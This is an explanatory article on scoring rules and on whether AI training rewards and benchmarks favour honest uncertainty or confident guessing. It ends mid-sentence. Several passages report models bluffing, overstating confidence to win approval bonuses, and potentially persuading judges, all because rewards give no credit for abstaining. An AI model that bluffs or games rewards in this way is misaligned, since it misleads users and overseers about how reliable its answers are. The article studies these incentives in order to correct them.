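# Which AI training signals reward honest uncertainty, and which reward bluffing

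## What makes a reward favour honest uncertainty

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecaster based on the probability they stated and what then happened. Scoring rules began as a way to grade weather forecasts, and statisticians have since developed a general theory of them. That theory is now also used in training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on numerical signals that mark some outputs as better than others. Almost any such signal favours one way of handling uncertainty over another, even if its designers never considered uncertainty. A little arithmetic is usually enough to tell whether a signal rewards a model for saying how sure it is or for guessing and sounding certain.

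Suppose a user asks what year the Suez Canal opened and, given what the model has learned, 1869 has a 70% chance of being correct. If developers give one point for a correct year and nothing otherwise, "1869" earns 0.7 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so the model learns to answer. "1869, though I'm not certain" earns the same as a flat "1869", so the reward gives the model no reason to mention its doubt.

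Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer, and the developers ask it to state a probability with that answer. If they reward it with that fraction of a point when the answer is right and the remainder of the point when it is wrong, the model maximises its expected reward by stating 100%. If they instead penalise it by the square of the gap between its stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), it minimises its expected penalty by stating 70%.

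In this report, the *report* is whatever the model says that could convey its uncertainty: a probability, a hedge such as "probably", a bare answer, or a refusal to answer, called *abstention*. The *belief* is the probability that the model's own information supports, whether or not the model states it. The *outcome* is the fact that settles the question, here whether 1869 is correct. *Bluffing* means answering when the belief doesn't support an answer, or sounding surer than the belief supports, because doing so earns more reward. *Over-hedging* means expressing more doubt than the belief supports, for the same reason. "Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that the model has a mental life, but it does refer to something in the model. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites earlier work that found internal states in language models that correlate with uncertainty.

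### Proper and improper rules

Write p for the belief and q for the probability the model states. For an answer that can only be right or wrong, a scoring rule consists of two payments for every possible q: S(q, 1) if the answer proves right and S(q, 0) if it proves wrong. A model with belief p that reports q can expect

E(q; p) = p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

The rule is *proper* if reporting one's true belief earns at least as much on average as any other report:

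E(p; p) ≥ E(q; p) for every p and every q.

A reward is *strictly proper* if reporting the true belief p earns more on average than any other report q. It is *improper* if some other report earns more on average than the true belief. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the same definition for outcomes of any kind, and tentatively credits the term "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

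The weak inequality allows some useless rules. Border points out in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design* that a rule that always gives the same reward is proper, even though it rewards honest and dishonest reports equally. The ordinary right-or-wrong reward has the same defect for stated confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) class it as only weakly proper in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The stated probability does not enter the formula, so an answer earns the same reward whether the model states 70% or 100% confidence.

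The US Weather Bureau met the problem of bad pay long before anyone trained a language model. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters could find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and by hedging he meant any forecast shaded to suit the score, in either direction. A good scheme, he wrote, "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way", and he proposed one for forecasts that take the form of probabilities. Today's version for a single yes-or-no event, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. (Brier added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large.)

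For the Suez answer, a report of 0.7 costs 0.3² = 0.09 if the year is right and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is wrong. Weighted by the belief, that comes to 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A report of 0.9 costs 0.25 on average and a report of 1.0 costs 0.30. The pattern behind these numbers is

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the confidence the model states. The 0.21 comes from not knowing the answer. Overstating or understating confidence by 20 points adds 0.04, so the Brier score penalizes bluffing and over-hedging equally.

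Two other strictly proper rules are in common use. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Higher is better, and there is no lower bound. The *spherical score* divides the probability given to what happened by the length of the vector (q, 1 − q). A right answer scores q / √(q² + (1 − q)²), and a wrong one scores (1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²).

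The *linear* rule, the one that pays q if right and 1 − q if wrong, is the odd one out. Its expected value at a belief of 0.7 is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which rises all the way to q = 1. An honest 0.7 earns 0.58 and a false claim of certainty earns 0.70. A belief of 51% would lead to the same advice, since 0.49 + 0.02q also peaks at q = 1. The table gives the average result of four possible reports by a model whose belief is 0.7.

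| Stated probability | Right-or-wrong (pay) | Linear (pay) | Brier (cost) | Log (score) | Spherical (pay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

People keep returning to the linear rule because it looks natural. It equals one minus the absolute gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so anyone who grades forecasts by their mean absolute error is using it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) repeats an earlier author's judgement that mean absolute error is "bad" and not worth reporting. Gneiting and Raftery show that the rule's counterpart for continuous quantities is also improper and encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the values they already think most likely.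 Tan and colleagues describe a similar rule proposed for language models in 2026, which penalises a model by the absolute difference between its confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy, and they note that this reward is not proper.

The infinite entry in the log column means that a single wrong answer given with complete certainty outweighs any number of good ones. This is defensible, since a forecaster should not call a possible event impossible. But answer keys contain mistakes, and the calibration review warns that a few wrong labels can dominate the total log score. The log score's advantage is that it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. Border notes that, with three or more possible outcomes, it is the only strictly proper rule with this feature, apart from rescaled versions of itself.

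### Why proper rules are convex

One result covers all these cases, and a graph explains most of it. The graph has the belief p on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the expected reward on the vertical axis. If the report is fixed at, say, 0.9 while the belief varies, the expected reward is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, S(0.9, 0) and S(0.9, 1). It therefore traces a straight line from S(0.9, 0) at the left edge to S(0.9, 1) at the right. Under the Brier score, negated to make it a reward, this line rises from −0.81 to −0.01 and passes through −0.25 at p = 0.7, which matches the table.

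Every other report has its own line. If a model always chooses the report with the highest expected reward, its expected reward at each belief p is given by the highest line at that point. These highest points form a curve, G(p). Because the curve is the maximum of straight lines, it is always *convex*, meaning that it bends upwards like a bowl. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.25 at p = 0.5, then rises back to 0 at p = 1.

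Under a proper rule, the highest line above each belief p is the line for the report p. No line rises above the curve, so that line touches the curve at p and is its tangent there. If the curve bends everywhere, each tangent touches it at only one point and the rule is strictly proper. Where the curve has a straight stretch, the beliefs along it share one tangent, and a model that holds one of them can report another without lowering its expected score.

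The construction also runs backwards. Draw any convex curve, take its tangent at q, and pay the forecaster the height of that tangent at the right edge if the answer is right and at the left edge if it is wrong:

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q) · G′(q) and S(q, 0) = G(q) − q · G′(q),

where G′ is the slope. Every curve of this kind yields a proper rule, and every proper rule arises from one, leaving aside some technical conditions about infinite scores. By Border's account McCarthy stated the theorem in 1956 without a proof, and Hendrickson and Buehler supplied a full one in 1971. Savage put the result for finite sets of outcomes into its familiar form, also in 1971. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits Gneiting and Raftery with the complete version.

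The drawing shows that the linear rule favours reports of 0 or 1 over honest uncertainty. The line for each report q runs from 1 − q on the left to q on the right, and all the lines cross at the centre. The upper halves of the lines for q = 0 and q = 1 form a V, and the lines for all other reports lie below it except at its corner. A report between 0 and 1 therefore has a lower expected reward than the better of the two extremes, unless the model's belief is exactly one half, when all reports tie.

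Gneiting and Raftery also discuss a "zero-one" score, which gives a point whenever the outcome that the forecast rated more likely occurs. Its curve is the same V, but here a report of 0.7 lies on the right arm itself, as does every other report above one half. The zero-one score is therefore proper, but a model with a belief of 70% gets the same expected score whether it reports "70%" or "99%".

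Reporting q when you believe p lowers your expected score by the vertical distance between the curve at p and the tangent drawn at q. For the Brier score, that distance is (q − p)² everywhere on the scale. For the log score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows quickly near the ends of the scale, where the curve turns steep. Overstating a belief of 99% as 99.9% loses 0.00008 under the Brier score and about 0.014 under the log score, more than a hundred times as much. The two scores' scales are not directly comparable, but near the middle, a misreport of the same size loses only about twice as much under the log score. Both scores are proper, but the log score's larger penalties near 0 and 1 give someone who cares about rare disasters a reason to choose it.

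The choice of scoring rule can also be described in terms of who will use the forecast. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, imagine a person who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. This person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. People who face different losses have different thresholds. Schervish showed, in a result that Gneiting and Raftery restate, that a proper rule is in effect a weighted mixture of such decisions. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, while the log score gives most weight to thresholds close to 0 and 1. Proper rules can also be built from thresholds for abstaining in the same way.

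A proper rule stays proper if one adds a constant, multiplies it by a positive number or adds a second proper rule. It stops being proper if one adds a bonus that varies only with the report. Suppose a model believes a claim with probability p and reports q. Its reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, plus a bonus of 0.2q because people like confident answers. Its expected reward is then −p(1 − p) − (q − p)² + 0.2q, which peaks at q = p + 0.1, so a model with a belief of 70% does best to report 80%. Halving the bonus halves the exaggeration. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* states the general result that any approval incentive that varies with the report moves the best report away from the truth, however small its weight.

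Rescaling a score can also make it reward dishonest forecasts. Meteorologists often convert a score into a "skill score", which measures improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

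### Calibration and informativeness

A model is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. Most people have this property in mind when they ask whether a model knows what it knows, and it helps people decide what to do. Gopalan and Hu prove that someone who has only perfectly calibrated forecasts to go on can do no better than to treat them as the true probabilities. So the umbrella owner can apply the 10% threshold without asking how the forecaster arrived at the number.

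However, calibration is easy to achieve. A model that gets 70% of a test right can be perfectly calibrated by attaching "70% sure" to every answer, but this doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A second model with the same accuracy might sort its answers into two equal groups, accurately marking one 95% and the other 45%. It is also calibrated, but its user can see which answers are more likely to be wrong.

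The Brier score separates them. The uniform model pays 0.21 per answer and the sorting model about 0.15. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* gives the general formula, which holds for any strictly proper rule:

score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

*Reliability*, despite its name, is the penalty for miscalibration, which is zero for both models. *Uncertainty* is the score from always stating the overall frequency, here 0.21. *Resolution* is the reward for telling cases apart. Each pile lies 25 percentage points from the average, and 0.25² is about 0.06, which is the difference between the two models' scores. A strictly proper rule therefore rewards both calibration and resolution in a single number.

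Brier made the same point with an example in which it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been calibrated and scored 0.21 on today's scale. The ten actual forecasts did better, scoring about 0.10, because they gave high probabilities on the wet occasions and low ones on the dry. Brier concluded that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies cannot by itself show that forecasts are useful, and that one also has to know how often the forecaster moved towards 0% or 100%.

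Gopalan and Hu observe that two calibrated forecasters can disagree about the same day, with one giving a 60% chance of rain and the other 30%. Each forecaster's probability matches how often it rains across the days given that probability, but the two forecasters group the days differently. For the same reason, "belief" has to mean the probability that the model's own information supports, because a model with better information may honestly report a different one.

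The standard measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A model may state hundreds of different confidence levels with only a few answers at each, so researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins and measure the gap in each bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It marks 60 of them at about 90% and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 80%. It marks the other 40 at about 60% and gets 22 right, an accuracy of 55%. The gaps are 10 and 5 points. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

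Expected calibration error (ECE) is popular because it is easy to read, but it makes a poor target. A model that says 70% to everything and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero. ECE can also change sharply when the predictions barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives an example with two cases, one where the outcome is always 0 and one where it is always 1. A predictor that says 1/2 for both has an ECE of zero. If it instead says 1/2 − ε for the first and 1/2 + ε for the second, with ε tiny, the ECE rises to almost one half, although no user could notice the change and the forecasts have, if anything, improved.

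Binning can hide this jump but doesn't remove it. With an odd number of equal bins, both predictions fall into the middle bin and the error vanishes, but with an even number, a boundary separates them and the full error returns. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) lists further work showing that binned estimates are biased and sensitive to how they are set up, so two laboratories that publish an ECE for the same model may be publishing different quantities. Gopalan and Hu favour a "smooth" calibration error, which changes only slightly when the predictions do and is about ε for the shifted predictor.

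ECE can still be useful for diagnosis. A Brier score of 0.21 might come from a well-calibrated model facing hard questions or an overconfident one facing easier questions, and the score alone does not show which. Reporting a calibration measure beside a proper score helps to separate the two cases.

### From forecasters to trained models

A weather forecaster can read the scoring formula and decide how to respond, but a formula usually affects a language model through *reinforcement learning*. In this method, a program produces outputs, each output receives a number (the *reward*), and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-reward outputs more likely. Researchers call the program being trained the *policy*. When the policy is a language model, it turns a prompt into a probability distribution over possible texts, and the algorithm draws samples from that distribution. Training aims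 to maximise the average reward across prompts and samples.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes both this objective and the standard reward for reasoning models, which is 1 if the answer matches a reference solution and 0 if it does not. According to *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), the standard reward gives models an incentive to guess when they are uncertain, as in the Suez Canal example.

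The theory fits reinforcement learning fairly well. Border's theorem assumes a forecaster who cares only about the average score. People often care about other things, such as avoiding one embarrassing miss or beating a colleague, but the stated goal of reinforcement learning is to maximise average reward. Some algorithms rescale rewards during training, however, which changes what the model is maximising.

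A proper reward gives honest reports the highest expected score, but it does not guarantee that training will produce them. A run may end too early, or the model may be unable to tell questions it has a 70% chance of getting right from those where the chance is 90%. Strictly proper rewards can also differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. Tan and colleagues arranged a family of rewards by which of the two they penalise less when the error is slight. The trained models tended to lean towards the less penalised error, even though honesty maximised expected reward under every strictly proper reward in the family.

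With that reservation, one can examine any training signal by asking four questions:

1. What is the report?
2. Against what does the signal score it?
3. Who decides that outcome?
4. Which report maximises expected reward?

A training signal cannot reward an expression of doubt that it doesn't register. If a grader extracts the year from an answer and discards the rest, "1869" and "probably 1869" get the same score. Whether the signal rewards honest uncertainty also depends on what it scores the answer against. This may be a fact about the world, such as the year a canal opened, or something that only tends to go along with the facts, such as a reader's approval. A scoring rule can be strictly proper for predicting approval without teaching a model anything about whether its answers are correct.

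It matters who decides the outcome because the definition of a proper rule assumes that the forecaster can't influence it, just as a weather forecaster can't make it rain. A language model sometimes can influence the outcome, by choosing an answer that is easy to forecast or by persuading the judge who will mark it. The last question can be answered with a calculation like those in the table, which holds the belief at 0.7, works out the average reward for each available report, and checks whether the honest report earns the most.

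## Next-token prediction as a scoring rule

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict a huge collection of text, piece by piece. This produces a *base model*, which continues documents but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant, typically with example conversations followed by reinforcement learning. The pretraining signal is the log score, which is strictly proper, but it rewards honest forecasts of text.

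*Tokens* are words or parts of words. At each position in a document, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss at that position is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that comes next, and training lowers the average loss. This loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so its average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. *TokenPB* (2026), a robotics paper, includes the short standard proof.

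Suppose that 60% of the documents containing the words "The canal opened in" continue with "1869" and 40% with "November". If the model gives "1869" probability q and "November" the rest, its expected loss is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

That comes to 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.673 at q = 0.6, 0.984 at q = 0.9 and infinity at q = 1. The minimum is at q = 0.6.

The same holds for whole documents. A document's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The log score therefore gives the same loss whether it is computed token by token or on the full sequence, as *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) concludes that predicting one token at a time is not in itself a statistical cause of false statements, although it may make some of them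 computationally harder to avoid.

Pretraining also meets a condition that many later signals don't. The model can't influence the outcome, because somebody wrote the document before training began.

### What the loss leaves out

Both continuations are true, so the 40% on "November" reflects how people phrase things, not doubt about the canal. Where most writers repeat a misconception, the loss is lowest when the model favours it too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) counts such copied errors among the causes of false output. The effects of learning to predict text can also extend to tasks that have nothing to do with likelihood, such as reversing a list. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* predicts, and gives evidence, that the probability of the words involved affects how well models do at such tasks.

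Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference between predicting and asserting with a sentence that names a woman and a restaurant and says she ate a tuna sandwich there last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model composes sentences like this from scratch, nearly all of them will be false.

Writers also tend to know what they are writing about. An obituary writer knows the person's date of birth and states it flatly. A base model that wasn't trained on that date predicts the obituary best by spreading its probability across the days of the year, with very little left for "I don't know", because obituaries rarely contain those words. When the model generates text, it draws one date and states it just as flatly. The model's probabilities were honest about its uncertainty, but a reader who sees only "7 March" can't tell that the model gave that date a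 1 in 365 chance.

Sampling a model several times can reveal how unsure it is, even when no single answer does. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A model can put its confidence into words, but pretraining treats "I'm 70% sure" as a string of tokens and scores it against how often writers use that phrase. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on classical Chinese, with no post-training. The model's internal signal of uncertainty grew stronger throughout training, but its text did not express uncertainty at any checkpoint.

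In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured both kinds of report in the same base models on a multiple-choice test. They first read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, then asked the model for a percentage for each option in turn. The expected calibration error for Qwen3 30B was 0.04 for the token probabilities and 0.40 for the stated percentages, and for Gemma 3 27B it was 0.10 and 0.52. The log score had trained the token probabilities directly, but had trained the stated percentages only as an imitation of how people write.

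### Why some errors follow from pretraining

A well-trained base model would produce some *hallucinations*, or plausible falsehoods, even if every training document were true. Kalai and Vempala proved this for a simple setting. Kalai and colleagues extended the proof in 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

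A model that only recites its training documents makes no errors, and neither does one that answers "I don't know" to everything, but both predict new text poorly. A perfect predictor would also make no errors, but training one would take an impossible amount of data. The proof therefore has to show why a good but imperfect predictor makes errors.

It does so by comparing generation with a simpler task, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". A classifier sees a series of statements and labels each one valid or erroneous. Half come from real text, which the researchers assume to be true, and half are random picks from the set of plausible errors. Any language model can act as the classifier. If V is the set of valid statements and E the set of errors, it accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The result is

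err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the classifier's error rate, and δ measures miscalibration.

The classifier can fail by accepting an error, which happens only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The test includes that error with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model generates it more than twice as often as the error causes a classification mistake.

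The classifier can also fail by rejecting a valid statement. The model should give the rejected statements about the same total probability as they have in real text, and δ is the difference between the two totals. At most |V| of the rejected statements are valid, and the model gives each a probability of 1/|E| or less, so together they hold at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the probability the model gives to rejected statements falls on errors.

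The log loss keeps δ small. If a model gave the accepted statements 70% of its probability when they make up 60% of real text, scaling that probability down would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the loss under this rescaling, so δ is zero at a minimum of the loss.

The unseen birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose real text always gives the date and the model assigns probability 1/365 to each day. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It misclassifies all the valid statements and none of the errors, so err_iiv is one half, and δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be 1, since that answer never appears in the real text, and its log loss would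 be infinite.

To apply this to a whole corpus, one needs to know how many facts are missing from it. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If many birthdays have turned up only once, many others probably haven't turned up at all. For facts with no pattern behind them, the bound becomes, with at least 99% probability,

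err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. The next term depends on the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays this is 364, so the term subtracts about half a percentage point. The term in N accounts for random variation in the sample, and subtracts 12 points for a million examples and half a point for a billion.

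If 20% of birthday facts appear once in a very large corpus, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The birthdays that appear once are used to estimate how many never appear, and the errors may fall on other birthdays. Country capitals appear many times, so the bound doesn't imply any errors on them. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate close to sr, the share of facts that appear once, so no one could raise the bound much in this setting.

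Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound has the same form, but it assumes no prompts, no abstentions and at most one fact per document. They suggest that if half of all posts about people's lunches describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunches it describes. They measure calibration over facts because calibration over tokens can be misleading. For example, old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated over tokens but wrote mostly gibberish.

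The later bound already allows for abstentions in the data, so adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't avoid it. Those examples also reflect what their writers didn't know, which may have little to do with what the model doesn't know.

Kalai and Vempala's title suggests that calibration is to blame, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that giving up calibration isn't enough to stop a model from hallucinating. In the same framework, what matters is the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call its innovation rate. A model can hallucinate only if this rate is above zero, and if it is, the model very probably will, calibrated or not. More training data can't eliminate hallucination while the rate stays above zero.

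In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in controlled simulations. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. This also fits Das and Srivastava's account, because extra weight on familiar examples should leave less probability for unfamiliar statements.

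The framework treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic or anything else a model can work out. Kalai and Vempala accept this and say there is no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow rules. The singleton argument also doesn't account for invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear many times and the singleton bound predicts few forced errors, yet models have been notorious for making references up. Kalai and colleagues reply that a lower bound allows for other causes, and plausibly suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

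Neither proof shows that assistants must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinating by outputting "I don't know" for every other question. They attribute the errors that survive post-training largely to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Early evidence that base models are calibrated came from multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), cite Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) on this setting. Plots from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterward.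 The plots don't test Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which concerns facts that a model generates freely.

Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They measured each model's confidence using the token probabilities of all four options.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
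|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The Brier score also got worse for all six, even though accuracy rose. Post-training raised the average calibration error by 0.13 without the chat format, and applying the format added almost 0.03. In a separate test, models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, depending on how the researchers asked.

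Multiple-choice tests don't show whether a model is also calibrated when it can phrase the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters.

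The explanation again relies on the log loss. If 70% of a model's responses fell in its largest group, but that group was right only 60% of the time, shifting probability away from it would lower the loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. This assumes that the test questions resemble a fair-sized part of the pretraining text. Calibration to the truth therefore depends on documents that mostly get such answers right.

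It also requires the model to be able to predict, before its first word, how its answers will be distributed, which a model often can't do when it reasons step by step. Base models that reasoned through maths problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the responses.

Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. To see which part of post-training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model. The second was trained further on example conversations, still with the log loss. The third also went through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and doesn't use a proper loss. Only the third was badly miscalibrated. This comparison covers a single family of models. The theory gives no reason to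 expect calibration under other training signals, though it doesn't rule it out.

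## Right-or-wrong grading and credit for declining to answer

Post-training often replaces the log score with a cruder right-or-wrong reward. If a program grades the answers, by comparing them with known solutions or running the model's code against tests, the reward is called a *verifier reward*. Developers use verifier rewards mainly in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where such checks are possible.

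Suppose a user asks for an obscure date, and the model's best candidate has a 10% chance of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, giving that date scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores about 0.003 on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right and therefore an average score above 0.

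Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that guesses scores higher on average than one that admits what it doesn't know. For example, a model might know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. It would score 60 if it admitted that it didn't know the rest. Guessing would raise its score to 64 on average, but it would also give an average of 36 wrong answers.

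Right-or-wrong grading does reward a model for using its beliefs to choose among candidate answers, since the most probable one has the highest expected score, however low its probability. But as with the Suez answer, stating a level of confidence doesn't change the score, so the reward does nothing to keep those statements accurate.

Some developers pay −1 for a wrong answer, which looks like a penalty for bluffing. Whether it works as one depends on the payment for abstention. If "I don't know" also gets −1, a guess with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average, which beats −1 whenever p is above zero. In general, if a right answer pays r, a wrong one w and an abstention a, answering pays more than abstaining when

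p > (a − w) / (r − w).

This break-even belief is zero whenever abstaining scores no higher than a wrong answer. Search tools don't change this. They may raise p, but when a search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

### How benchmarks score abstention

Developers also compare models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks with published scores. Even when a benchmark isn't used in training, its scores influence which training methods developers keep and which models they release. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for the hallucinations that remain after post-training.

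To support this, they examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025. Most came from two curated leaderboards. The others were SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so a bluff may well outscore an honest refusal.

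Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time. But its main score is still plain accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues point out that measuring calibration error can't replace penalizing false statements. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

The audit shows what these tests reward. It doesn't measure how much of any model's bluffing comes from developers' pursuit of scores, and ten benchmarks are a small sample. HELM, the project behind one of the leaderboards, runs hundreds of other evaluations, and some of them accept "I don't know". In one bias test, a Christian and a Muslim flee an explosion, and the question is who planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell.

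By late 2026 at least one prominent ranking had started to penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, includes AA-Omniscience among the nine evaluations in its overall index. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced this benchmark with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its net score runs from −100 to 100 and effectively gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one. By the formula above, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure.

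The overall index weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%, rather than using that net score, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25, it can expect to gain from answering one of the declined questions only if it is at least about two-thirds sure of the answer.

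A ratio of this kind is awkward as a scoring rule because the confidence above which answering has a better expected score than abstaining depends on the model's other results. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the previous version of the index gave the two components equal weight. With equal weights, the same model's score would fall slightly if it replaced one abstention with an answer certain to be correct, because its accuracy would rise by one point but its hallucination rate would rise from 25/50 to 25/49, a little more than one point.

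Most of the index still works differently. A refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a physics test called CritPt and two sets of command-line tasks together make up 45% of it, and all four count only correct or passing results. AutomationBench-AA, worth 5%, gives some reason for restraint, because an agent that breaks a rule of an office task scores zero, while one that stops before finishing keeps credit for what it has completed.

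Models have changed along with the tests. VentureBeat reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, got 54% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, so it rarely declined. Artificial Analysis now lists a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The two figures come from different versions of the test, and there is no evidence that the test caused the change. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

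### Paying for abstention above a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty that depends on a stated threshold, t. A right answer earns 1, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with belief p that answers can expect

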